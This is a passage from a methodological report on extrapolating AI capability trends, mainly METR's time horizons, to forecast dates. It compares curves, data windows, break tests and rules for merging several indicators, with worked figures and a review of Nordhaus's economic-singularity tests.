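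Suppose a response takes twelve months and must have a 95% chance of being ready before the pole. In this version of the model, it must begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The illustration starts at 4.5 months, so a response begun then would miss the 95% requirement.

Johansen and Sornette argue that random disturbances become negligible near the pole, because the growing quantity dwarfs them. Their argument assumes that the disturbances are bounded in size and add to the growth. In the model by Li and colleagues, the random steps are proportional to the current level, so they never become negligible. A forecaster can judge which assumption suits an indicator by checking whether its fluctuations stay the same size in raw units or in percentage terms as it grows.

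### An infinite expected wait

Uncertainty about ε has a stronger effect than randomness. In the limit of tiny steps, the time to the pole is 1/(εg), where g is today's relative growth rate, so the wait exceeds t months whenever ε lies between zero and 1/(gt). If the forecaster's distribution for ε gives some weight to values arbitrarily close to zero, the probability of a wait longer than t falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for the expected wait to be finite. Li and colleagues prove that the same holds with random steps, so the expected wait is infinite even if the forecaster is certain that ε is positive.

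In their example, the 90% interval for the returns to research, r, runs from 0.727 to 2.094. A pole exists only if r is above 1, which has a 74% probability. If it exists, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. A forecaster who simulates such a model and averages the dates will get a number that tends to grow with the number of simulations. The median and other percentiles are stable, but a forecaster who reports them also needs to report the 26% probability that there is no pole.

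Observing the process would eventually show whether ε is positive, but perhaps too late to help. Li and colleagues consider an observer who sees every step and knows both the starting rate and the exact acceleration to test for. The observer must decide once between steady exponential growth and acceleration, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If each step is a 1% improvement, the observer needs 130 steps, which leaves ten months on average before the pole. If each step doubles capability, nine steps are enough, but they take 17.3 months on average and leave only 1.7 months.

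Even a clearly positive ε does not guarantee a pole in a real system. As with Ord's rounds of minimum length, any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it in research removes the pole in a deterministic version of the model. With ε as above and a delay of three months, the logarithm of capability instead doubles about every 6.4 months. An interval for the pole therefore also assumes that there is no such delay, and the fit does not widen the interval to allow for one.

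## Changing the curve and the data window

Each interval in the last two sections assumes one curve and one set of data points. A forecaster can see how much those choices matter by changing them and recomputing the date. For METR's time horizons, switching from one reasonable curve or data window to another can move the date outside the 95% interval from the first choice.

### Four curves through the same data

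Jonas Moss's reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), tests the choice of curve. METR first estimates each AI model's horizon and then draws a line through the horizons. Moss estimated everything together with an item response model, which examiners have used since the 1960s to put students and questions on one scale. Each AI model has an ability θ. Each task has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is high if the task sharply separates strong models from weak ones. The probability p that a model completes a task follows from

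ln(p/(1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

Difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but individual tasks deviate widely from that line. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

Moss treats ability as a smooth function of release date plus a deviation for each model. If ability rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially. Moss also tried a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve. This power law makes ability proportional to a power of elapsed time, so it has no pole, unlike the power laws in earlier sections. The table gives the mean crossing dates at 50% success, with 95% credible intervals.

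| Curve for ability | Parameters | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating (S-curve) | 4 | almost never | almost never |

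Moss takes the second threshold, 125 years, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that uses it to mark the full automation of coding. The linear and quadratic curves give dates 10 months apart for the first threshold and 31 months apart for the second. For the second threshold, the quadratic curve's mean date is a year and a half before the linear curve's interval begins.

A month in this table is apparently 730 calendar hours rather than 167 working hours. Moss's linear curve doubles every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). At that rate, a trend that reaches one month in September 2028 would have been at 3.6 hours in December 2025 if a month is 730 hours, but at 49 minutes if it is 167, far below what METR was measuring by then. The linear curve would reach 167 hours about nine months earlier, in December 2027, close to the January 2028 date in the six-point example. If the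 125 years are also calendar years, the linear date for 125 working years would be about nine months earlier too.

The quality of the fit helps little in choosing a curve. Moss scored each curve on how well it predicted results left out of the fit, and the totals differed by at most about six points on a logarithmic scale. The Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.067 for all four. But this test could hardly have separated the curves, because each AI model has its own deviation from the trend, so the estimate of its ability comes mostly from its results on other tasks, whatever the curve. Leaving out every result of the newest models would be a harder test.

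Moss concludes that the forecaster's prior largely determines the date. AI coding assistants chose the priors for this analysis, and Moss thought these priors looked reasonable but did not test others. Moss also fitted a curve with a pole. The posterior distribution for the pole's date, which combines the prior with the data, hardly differed from the prior, so it mostly reflected an assumption.

### The replies from METR's statisticians

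Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's original study, pointed out that METR's data go back to 2019. Moss added the older models, which brought the four scores even closer together, to within about three points. The older models also put a visible kink in the trend, which a single smooth curve fits poorly.

Most of the discussion concerned the 80% success horizon, which Moss defines in two ways. The "typical" horizon is for a task of average difficulty for its length, and the "marginal" horizon is for a task picked at random. The marginal horizon is shorter because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's typical 80% horizon is 21 minutes and the marginal one is 0.8 minutes, while METR had reported about 15 minutes. Using the marginal definition moves the predicted date for a 125-year horizon from December 2032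 to August 2034 under the linear trend, and from February 2030 to December 2030 under the quadratic trend.

Moss wrote that METR computes something like the typical horizon. METR's side replied that METR fits its curve to all tasks of each length, easy and hard, so the curve already reflects much of the spread and is closer to the marginal definition. Moss withdrew the claim but doubted that METR's figure exactly matches either definition.

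Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model. Barry agreed that the marginal definition is the right one, but got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the best recent models, while Moss's were roughly a tenth as long as METR's. Barry guessed that Moss had included tasks whose human times are only estimates, which would make errors in those estimates look like real differences in difficulty. The twentyfold disagreement between Barry and Moss is 4.3 doublings, or about a year and a half at Moss's doubling time.

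### How fast the doublings shrink

A curve that bends upwards needs a parameter for how quickly it bends. In notes published by METR (2026), Kwa cites the AI Futures Project's model, in which a "doubling difficulty growth factor" controls how far the growth of time horizons departs from an exponential. Changing this parameter alone can move the predicted date of the first AI system that automates coding between 2028 and 2050, and Kwa notes that there is little data on it.

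A simple version shows why the date is so sensitive. Suppose the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes f times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

D(1 − fⁿ)/(1 − f) months

or nD months if f is exactly 1. Going from 16 hours to 125 working years, or 250,000 hours, takes 13.9 doublings. If the first takes four months, the whole climb takes 31 months with f = 0.9, 56 months with f = 1 and 111 months with f = 1.1. For f below 1 there is also a pole, at D/(1 − f), which is 40 months for f = 0.9.

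GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are 6.5 doublings apart. With f = 0.9, the doubling time would have halved between them. This gradual shortening is hard to distinguish from a single jump in the growth rate followed by a constant doubling time, but the two imply very different dates for a distant threshold.

### A curve with a ceiling

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues published a sigmoid (logistic) curve with its inflection, the point where growth starts to slow, in June 2025. Refitting the curve to the horizons of the 15 models they used gives a ceiling of about three and a half hours.

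Ge and colleagues compare curves by mean squared error in minutes, which is 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that the comparison is not fair. They fitted the sigmoid by minimising this error, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Three more elaborate curves in the comparison were fitted using a third criterion, the likelihood of the task results. An exponential fitted directly to the minutes has an error of about 85, so four-fifths of the gap comes from the fitting method. The sigmoid still has the smaller error, but it has one more parameter and achieves this partly by fitting the early models badly. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of under a minute, compared with METR's value at the time of 5.4 minutes.

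Later models are a better test. For February 2026, the refitted sigmoid gives a horizon of about 3.0 hours, and an exponential fitted to the logarithms of the same 15 horizons gives about 2.9 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a measured horizon of 12 hours. The lowest of METR's alternative estimates for this model, which uses only private tasks and corrects for noise in the task lengths, is 5 hours 9 minutes. Both curves were therefore too low, but the exponential reaches these values later, while the sigmoid levels off below them.

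Adding one data point that was available before publication would have changed the result. The list of 15 models ends with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days later, and METR added it to its results in December with a horizon of 289 minutes. If we include it, the sigmoid's inflection moves from June 2025 to July 2026, and a sigmoid with a ceiling of 17 hours fits the raw values as well as an exponential with no ceiling. METR had warned that logistic fits can be unstable in this way.

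Ge and colleagues have a second argument that does not depend on that fit. They treat a model's capability as the product of two components, the base model and its training in step-by-step reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. They prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflections grows roughly exponentially until the last component levels off. In their fit of this product, the base component reaches its inflection in November 2024 and the reasoning component in June 2026, and the combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. On this view, the exponential growth comes from successive breakthroughs and needs new ones to continue, which cannot be predicted from past horizons.

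The preprint presented its curve as a competing hypothesis and treated continued exponential growth as plausible. The machine-learning conference ICML lists a version with a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract of that version still says the inflection point has passed. According to Newsroom America, however, METR found in November 2026 that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

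*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* grants that every exponential eventually flattens, but this doesn't establish when. A forecaster who expects a ceiling still has to argue that it lies below the threshold.

### How far back the data go

In January 2026, METR published three doubling times for its time horizons: 196 days using models since 2019, 131 days using models since 2023, and 89 days using models since 2024. At these rates, going from 16 hours to a work-month of 167 hours takes 22, 15 or 10 months. METR's 95% interval for the 131-day estimate is 107 to 161 days, which excludes the other two. The interval comes from resampling the tasks and attempts, so it does not include the uncertainty from choosing a starting year.

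A trend fitted to a short window reflects a change in the growth rate sooner but estimates the rate less precisely. If models come out at a steady pace, halving the window halves both the number of points and the time they span. That divides S, the sum of squared distances from the average date, by eight and makes the standard error of the slope 2.8 times as large.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's measurements show the trend over several years but are too noisy to show it over shorter periods. It gives the example of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose confidence intervals overlap even though the second model was released 15 months later and is clearly more capable. But models share much of their error, so comparisons between them are a little more precise than their separate intervals suggest.

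The right window also depends on why growth sped up. *METR Time Horizons* reads METR's January update as growth of ten times a year (a doubling time of 110 days), but expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies cannot keep rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful attempts) once it takes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. A forecaster who accepts this should use the recent rate for the next year or so and a slower one after that. Someone who expects AI systems to speed up their own development would switch to a faster one instead.

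A claim that growth has accelerated compares two slopes, so it depends on the data window chosen for each. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 is sensitive to this choice. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate is 20% higher than METR's baseline, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.6.

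### Leaving out one model

In the six-point example from the section on fitting one trend, the fitted line reaches 167 hours on 14 January 2028. Removing GPT-4 leaves only the five models from February to November 2025. The slope then rises from 2.39 to 3.10 doublings a year, so the doubling time falls from 5.0 months to 3.9. The crossing date moves seven months earlier, to 18 June 2027.

The interval widens much more than the date moves. S falls from 4.62 to 0.34 because most of the spread in dates came from GPT-4, and the multiplier q rises from 2.78 to 3.18 because only three degrees of freedom remain. As a result, g, which is larger when the data determine the slope less precisely, rises from 0.03 to 0.29. Fieller's interval then runs from October 2026 to October 2029, or 37 months instead of 14.

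Leaving out any one of the other five models moves the date by less than a month. Forecasters should run this check routinely, since it takes only one refit per data point. If a single point moves the date by half a year, readers need to know which point it is and how well it was measured.

To justify dropping GPT-4, a forecaster would need evidence that it belongs to an earlier, slower trend; its influence on the fit is not enough. The line fitted to the five later models, extended back to March 2023, gives a horizon of 1.1 minutes, which is 1.7 doublings below GPT-4's measured 3.5 minutes. The standard error of a prediction that far back is 1.24 doublings, so the gap is 1.4 standard errors, and significance at the 5% level would require 3.18. The comparison therefore neither shows a break in the trend nor rules one out.

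### Testing for a break in the trend

The calculation with GPT-4 is a version of the Chow test, which checks whether two parts of a series follow the same line. It requires a break date fixed in advance. For a trend that may change slope without jumping, a forecaster can instead fit a line with a hinge at date τ:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before τ and b + c afterwards. If c is clearly different from zero, the trend has a break.

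Epoch AI used this method in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. It took the 17 record-setting scores on its capabilities index between December 2021 and December 2025, tried 5,000 possible break dates, and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. The best date was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The Akaike criterion (AIC) was 48.8 for a single line and 43.6 for the hinged one, an evidence ratio of 13.5 to 1 in favor of the hinge. When Epoch resampled the data, the break date's 90% interval ran from March 2023 to August 2024. If a forecaster starts the data window at the break, the window's start date has the same 17-month uncertainty.

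Searching for the break date makes the evidence for a break look stronger than it is, because even a series without a break has some date at which a hinge improves the fit. Without the AIC's penalties, Epoch's figures show an improvement of 9.2 in twice the log-likelihood. If the date were fixed in advance, an improvement above 3.84 would be significant at the 5% level in a large sample. If the forecaster searches the middle 70% of a long series with no trend, the cut-off is about 8.7. Epoch's series is short and has a trend, so neither cut-off applies exactly, but the second better reflects the effect of searching.

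A simulation can supply the right cut-off:

1. Fit a single line to the data.
2. Generate many artificial series from that line, with the same dates and the same scatter.
3. Search each one for its best break, exactly as in the real data.
4. Count how often the improvement is at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value.

A smooth curve may fit the data as well as a line with a sudden break, so evidence against a single line is not necessarily evidence for a break. Epoch did not compare its hinge with smooth exponential growth. The choice affects the predicted date because a hinged line continues at its new slope, while a curve that bends smoothly keeps getting steeper. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI compared several curves by how well they predict data not used to fit them, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including the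 logarithm of METR's horizon.

The unit of measurement can also change the curvature of a trend. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI systems. If ability had grown steadily, horizons would therefore have risen quickly through this range and more slowly beyond it. Instead, horizons grew faster beyond it, so ability probably accelerated more than the chart of horizons suggests.

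### Searching for a window

A forecaster who tries several windows and reports only one has also searched among results, even without aiming for a particular date. The six-point example has ten unbroken runs of at least three models, and fitting a line to each gives crossing dates from February 2027 to April 2028. The four runs that include GPT-4 give dates from January to April 2028, and the six without it give February to September 2027. The forecaster could defend almost any of these windows afterwards, for example by saying that it starts with the first reasoning model in the list, or that it leaves out the latest model because its horizon is the least certain.

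Seismologists have studied how misleading such a search can be. Some had claimed that the energy released by smaller earthquakes accelerates before a large one, along a curve like those used to estimate a pole. Researchers often chose the area, the period and sometimes the range of magnitudes separately for each large earthquake to make the acceleration as strong as possible. Hardebeck, Felzer and Michael (2008) tested the claim on earthquakes in California, Nevada and Sumatra. By choosing areas and periods in the same way, they could also find a deceleration before the same earthquakes.

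They then ran the search on artificial earthquake catalogues built without any such acceleration. When the artificial earthquakes clustered in space and time, as real ones do, the search found acceleration similar to that in the real data. A forecaster can check a trend the same way by generating series with a constant growth rate, running the whole window search on each, and counting how often the result has as early a date or as good a fit as the real data gave.

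The simplest protection is to choose the data window before seeing any predicted dates, using a rule that does not depend on them, such as "all models measured on the current task set". This is rarely possible with published data, because the forecaster has already seen the chart.

### Every combination in one table

A forecaster who cannot justify a single choice can report the result of every defensible combination. The next table shows the wait, in months, from a horizon of 16 hours to each of two thresholds, for every combination of METR's three data windows and two task sets with two curves. One curve has a constant doubling time, and in the other each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

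| Task set and window | Doubling time | Work-month, constant | Work-month, shrinking | Work-year, constant | Work-year, shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, since 2024 | 89 days | 10 | 9 | 20 | 15 |
| New tasks, since 2023 | 131 days | 15 | 13 | 30 | 22 |
| New tasks, since 2019 | 196 days | 22 | 19 | 45 | 34 |
| Old tasks, since 2024 | 109 days | 12 | 11 | 25 | 19 |
| Old tasks, since 2023 | 165 days | 18 | 16 | 38 | 28 |
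| Old tasks, since 2019 | 196 days | 22 | 19 | 45 | 33 |

The 24 results range from 9 to 45 months and depend most on the window and the threshold. On the new tasks, using data since 2024 instead of 2019 more than halves the wait in every column. Changing the curve alters the wait for the work-month by three months at most, but shortens the wait for the work-year by about a quarter. The two task sets give nearly the same results for the longest window, partly because METR did not re-measure the oldest models.

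The spread of the table can't be read as a confidence interval, or the share of entries below a given value as a probability, because adding another short window would add early dates without adding any evidence. All the entries also share the same starting level and many of the same models, so an error in those would shift every entry. If the starting horizon should be 8 hours, every entry with a constant doubling time rises by one doubling time, which is three to six and a half months.

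The table should also include curves that never reach the threshold, with "never" in place of a date. The sigmoid with a ceiling of three and a half hours is no longer defensible, but METR's measurements do not rule out a ceiling of, say, 100 hours, which is below both thresholds. If the forecaster leaves such curves out, every reported date is conditional on growth continuing, and the forecaster should state that condition beside the table.

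## Merging several dates into one

A forecaster who extrapolates several indicators gets several dates and usually wants to publish one. The rule used to merge them can affect the result more than the uncertainty within each trend does. Suppose that at the start of 2026, extrapolating three indicators gives dates of 2028.0, 2031.0 and 2040.0 (in decimal years) for the same event, with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 6 years and normal, independent errors. Depending on the rule, the merged date falls anywhere from 2027.9 to 2040.2.

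| Rule | Pooled date | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2033.0 ± 2.1 | All three estimate one date, equally well |
| Inverse-variance weights | 2028.8 ± 0.9 | All three estimate one date, and the stated errors are right |
| One shared pole | 2028.8 ± 0.9 | All series go to infinity on the same day |
| Random effects | 2030.4 ± 2.1 | Each indicator has its own bias, and the biases average out to zero |
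| Average of probabilities | 2033.0 ± 6.3 | One indicator is right, and nobody knows which |
| Average of quantiles | 2033.0 ± 3.0 | Each distribution is a shifted or stretched version of one shared forecast |
| Composite index | 2029.9 ± 1.3 | Progress on one indicator makes up for delay on another |
| First to cross | 2027.9 ± 1.1 | Any one indicator is enough |
| Last to cross | 2040.2 ± 5.6 | The event needs all three |

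A causal model is also an option, but it needs more information than three dates.

### Several estimates of one date

The plain average of n dates x₁ to xₙ has a standard deviation of √(Σσᵢ²)/n, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of date i. In the example this is √41/3, or 2.1 years.

Inverse-variance weighting gives precise estimates more influence:

pooled date = Σ(xᵢ/σᵢ²)/Σ(1/σᵢ²), with standard deviation 1/√Σ(1/σᵢ²)

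The weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/36, so the three indicators get 78%, 20% and 2% of the total. If the stated errors are correct and independent, no other weighted average is more precise.

Each σᵢ comes from a fit, and earlier sections showed how easily a fit understates its own error. Inverse-variance weighting then gives too much weight to the indicators whose errors are most understated. If the first indicator's true error is 3 years instead of 1, the pooled date should be 2030.8 ± 1.6, two years later and almost twice as uncertain. If the third indicator's fit gives an error of half a year, its weight rises from 2% to 76% and the pooled date moves to 2037.3 ± 0.4. A hyperbola drawn through three points leaves no residuals, so if its variance is taken to be zero, it gets all the weight.

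The weights also favour early dates, because the error in a crossing date, measured in years, grows with the distance to the threshold. As a share of the wait from 2026, the three errors in the example are 50%, 40% and 43%, so the indicators are about equally precise in relative terms. Averaging the logarithms of the waits with inverse-variance weights gives 2031.7, nearly three years later than averaging the dates.

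With hyperbolas, a forecaster can skip the separate dates and fit every series at once with one shared pole, t_s. For each candidate pole, SSEᵢ(t_s) is the smallest sum of squared errors that series i can reach, and the estimate is the pole that minimises

Σ SSEᵢ(t_s)/sᵢ²

where sᵢ is the scatter of series i. Leaving out the division by sᵢ² lets the series with the largest units decide the date. When the separate poles have normal errors, as in the example, the joint fit gives the same answer as inverse-variance weighting. When a series has a lopsided profile, the joint fit keeps its shape, which is an advantage.

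A joint fit always returns a shared pole, whether or not there is one. The check is to compare it with separate fits. Giving each series its own pole reduces the weighted sum of squares by

Q = Σ(xᵢ − pooled date)²/σᵢ²

In the example, Q is 5.33, which is below the 5% cut-off of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom (three dates minus one pooled value). Although the three dates span twelve years, the test therefore does not reject a single common date, largely because the third date is so imprecise.

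Random effects, a method from medical meta-analysis, allow for the disagreement. Each indicator gets a bias of its own, drawn from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and the weights become 1/(σᵢ² + τ²). With wᵢ = 1/σᵢ², the usual estimate, due to Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird, is

τ² = (Q − (n − 1))/(Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ)

or zero if that is negative. Here it is 3.33/0.446 = 7.5, so τ is 2.7 years. The weights even out to 52%, 38% and 10%, and the pooled date is 2030.4 ± 2.1.

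Random effects reduce the extra weight given to an indicator with an overconfident error estimate, because no indicator can have a variance below τ². But three dates give only a very rough estimate of τ. If τ were 6 years, the result would be 2031.7 ± 3.9. The method also can't correct a bias that all the indicators share, since it assumes that the biases cancel.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

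The rules so far average dates. A forecaster can instead average whole distributions, in two ways that give different answers.

Averaging probabilities means taking the mean, across indicators, of the probability that the event has happened by a given year. The variance of the resulting mixture is the average of the indicators' variances plus the variance of their predicted dates. In the example, this is 13.7 + 26, which gives a standard deviation of 6.3 years. The mixture is also lopsided, with a mean of 2033.0 but a median of 2030.7.

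To average quantiles, the forecaster averages the indicators' dates at each percentile, such as the 10th, rather than their probabilities at each date. If the indicators' distributions are normal, the result is also normal, and its mean and standard deviation are the averages of theirs, here 2033 ± 3. Its 80% interval runs from 2029.2 to 2036.8, while the mixture's runs from 2027.3 to 2043.1.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that the probability average and the quantile average always have the same mean, and that the quantile average is never wider. They also found that the quantile average did better on professional forecasts of US economic growth and inflation.

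That result may not carry over to dates extrapolated from trends. Professional inflation forecasters answer the same question about the near future from similar information, so much of their disagreement is noise. Three indicators give different dates because they measure different things, and at most one of them may be a good guide to the event. The quantile average peaks in 2033, five standard deviations from the first indicator's date. The mixture still shows this disagreement, so it is the safer default when the forecaster doubts the indicators. It also requires no assumption about how the indicators' errors are correlated.

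### Indicators that measure different things

Sometimes the dates were never estimates of one quantity. If an event requires long time horizons, high reliability and low cost, it happens when the last of the three arrives. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that indicator i has crossed by time t, then for independent indicators

P(all have crossed by t) = F₁(t) × F₂(t) × F₃(t)

P(at least one has crossed by t) = 1 − (1 − F₁(t))(1 − F₂(t))(1 − F₃(t))

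The third indicator almost completely determines the date in the first formula, and its median is 2040. The second formula suits cases where any one of several routes would lead to the event, and the first indicator mostly determines the date it gives.

Under both rules, the predicted date depends on the number of indicators. If five independent estimates have the same mean and a standard deviation of 3 years, the latest is on average 3.5 years after that mean and the earliest 3.5 years before it. Adding indicators for thoroughness therefore shifts the predicted date without providing any new information about the event.

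A composite index merges the indicators before fitting. Suppose each indicator rises in a straight line from 0 at the start of 2026 to 1 at its threshold. The three rise by 1/2, 1/5 and 1/14 a year, so their average rises by 0.257 a year and reaches 1 after 3.9 years. The index therefore predicts the event for a date when the first indicator is at 1.94 and the third is only at 0.28. That is reasonable if the indicators are noisy measures of one underlying ability, but wrong if each is a separate requirement. An indicator measured in smaller units also has more influence on the index unless the forecaster standardises it first.

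### A causal model

A causal model describes how the event comes about and uses the indicators to set its parameters. The AI Futures Project's model is the best-known example for automated coding. It projects effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for software improvements. It uses the indicators only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need.

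This handles dependence between indicators in a way that no average of dates can. Suppose compute drives all three trends in the example and its growth halves from 2026 onwards. The wait from 2026 to each date doubles, so the dates become 2030, 2036 and 2054, and inverse-variance weighting now gives 2031.7. The change in compute growth alone moves the pooled date by more than three times its stated standard deviation.

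Merging several dates into one requires more assumptions. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters. Its predicted date is very sensitive to one of them, the factor for shrinking doublings described in the previous section. METR's alternative has 8 parameters and relies on more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up the work. METR acknowledges that complex models can be more accurate, but warns that they are also more prone to overfitting and harder to understand.

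### How many indicators are there really?

Averaging reduces error only to the extent that the errors are independent. If n estimates have the same standard deviation σ and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has the variance

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

An average of independent estimates has variance σ²/n, so the n correlated ones are worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five indicators, the number behind the published date of 18 July 2034 that the next section audits, count as 5/4.2 = 1.2 if ρ is 0.8. Adding more hardly helps, because however many there are, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 1.25.

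The correlation that matters, ρ, is between the errors in the dates. If we treat each error as the sum of a part that all indicators share and a separate part specific to each indicator, ρ is the shared part's fraction of the variance. When ρ is 0.8, the shared part has twice the standard deviation of the separate part. The next table applies this to five estimates, each with a standard deviation of 3 years.

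| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of indicators | 5 | 1.2 |
| Standard deviation of the average (years) | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Average gap between earliest and latest date (years) | 7.0 | 3.1 |

The estimates in the last row are correlated, so they lie closer together than independent ones would, whether or not they are right. A forecaster who calculates the error of the average from the scatter of the five dates will get about 0.6 years, when the real figure is 2.7 years.

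Inverse-variance weighting can in principle account for correlation, but the result depends heavily on the correlation assumed. With only the first two dates, 2028 ± 1 and 2031 ± 2, a correlation of 0.5 gives the second date no weight at all. At 0.8 its weight is minus one-third, and the pooled date is 2027, earlier than both. The arithmetic is correct, since an error that both share is probably larger in the less precise estimate. But nobody knows the correlation well enough to rely on these weights, and most forecasters would do better to keep simple weights and widen the interval.

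### Do converging trends raise confidence?

In the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count the ability to compare independent trends among the strengths of trend extrapolation. They name three such trends: the growth of training compute, the rate at which AI models max out benchmarks, and the growth of time horizons. Confidence should increase when these trends converge and fall when they diverge.

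This is right for independent trends, but these three are not independent. Companies train better models by using more compute, which has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010 according to the review, and better models score higher on benchmarks and complete longer tasks. If investors cut spending on data centres, all three trends would slow. With a correlation of 0.8, three trends count as 1.15 independent ones, and combining them reduces the standard deviation by only 7% compared with a single trend.

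The other half of the claim is more plausible. Closely related trends should give similar dates, so if their dates are ten years apart, at least one of the curves or thresholds is probably wrong.

Much of the evidence suggests that AI benchmarks share a strong common factor. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that a few underlying dimensions explain most of the differences between language models on standard benchmarks. However, Sarma and colleagues cite work by Dan Hendrycks and others that scores AI models on ten domains of human cognition. GPT-5 reached 57% overall but had severe deficits in some domains, including long-term memory. A test of long-term memory might therefore give a date more independent of those from other benchmarks, and probably later.

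Neither result supplies a value for ρ. Two benchmarks can rank models almost identically even if the errors in their thresholds are unrelated, and benchmarks with weakly correlated scores can still depend on the same budget. The correlation between the raw series doesn't supply a value either, because any two rising series have a correlation near 1. A better method is to bootstrap the models, use the same draw for every indicator, and correlate the resulting dates. This captures errors that come from the choice of models but misses a future slowdown that would hit every trend, so the estimate of ρ is likely to be too low.

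Sarma and colleagues extend the argument to whole forecasting methods. Expert surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates, and the review takes this as a stronger signal because it considers the methods independent. They are less independent than that suggests, because the people behind them see the same model releases and read each other's forecasts. The review gives better advice elsewhere, where it tells readers to understand the models behind the forecasts instead of averaging the forecasts as independent data points.

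The same review shows why dates must refer to the same event before they are merged. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Averaging the two gives a date around 2081, which is not a forecast of either event.

### Nordhaus's tests of an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) uses several indicators without averaging them. He asks whether growth is about to accelerate sharply as computers replace human labour, and dates the singularity to when economic growth passes 20% a year. His model predicts how other economic statistics should change as the singularity approaches, and he checks each prediction against US data. The results below come from the working-paper version, whose data end around 2015.

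| Indicator | Verdict | Implied wait |
|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour | Ambiguous | none given |
| Productivity growth is accelerating | Negative | none given |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | 100 ± 20 years |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | none given |
| Information capital's share of all capital is rising | Positive | more than 100 years |
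| Productivity is accelerating outside information technology | Negative | none given |

The dates come from linear extrapolation. In the model's simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. Nordhaus extends the share's recent rise of 0.47 percentage points a year, which brings it to 80% in about 2100. This implies a starting share of roughly 40%, since a rise of 40 points at that rate takes 85 years.

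The ±20-year range reflects the choice of data window and looks too narrow. In the same analysis, the rise since 1990 is only about 0.2 points a year, and at that rate the remaining 40 points would take 200 years.

Nordhaus concludes from the two positive tests that the singularity might be 100 years away or more. This merging rule uses only the indicators that gave a date, so the date is conditional on the other four being wrong or changing course. In his model, a singularity would eventually show up in all of these statistics, which suggests the last-to-cross rule. Under that rule, the 2015 tests gave no date. A negative test does not rule out a later singularity, however, because productivity growth that is not accelerating now could accelerate later.

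The six tests also overlap. Two concern productivity, and the shares and ratios of capital are linked by accounting. The forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* lists a slightly different set of six, which one commenter sorts into two classes of evidence: productivity, which isn't accelerating, and trends in capital and information technology, which are compatible with a singularity only in a century or more. If six tests are equivalent to two independent ones, their average correlation is 0.4 by the formula for the effective number.

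On economic arguments alone, the commenter would put the probability of a singularity by 2100 somewhat below 50%. Roodman's model, described in the section on poles, gave a median of 2047 from a much longer record of economic output. The commenter thinks that date ignores that stagnation tends to persist, and would add at least 20 to 40 years, giving 2067 to 2087. The commenter does not consider Nordhaus's method inherently more trustworthy than Roodman's, because it relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data. Another participant points out that it also makes more theoretical assumptions. The two forecasts are half a century apart because they use different models, so the uncertainty interval around either one does not account for the gap.

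Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* finds that economic considerations give no good reason to dismiss the possibility of transformative AI this century. This is compatible with Nordhaus's results, because his indicators measure whether an acceleration is already visible in the economy and would detect a sudden acceleration only after it had begun.

### The AI Futures Project's three anchors

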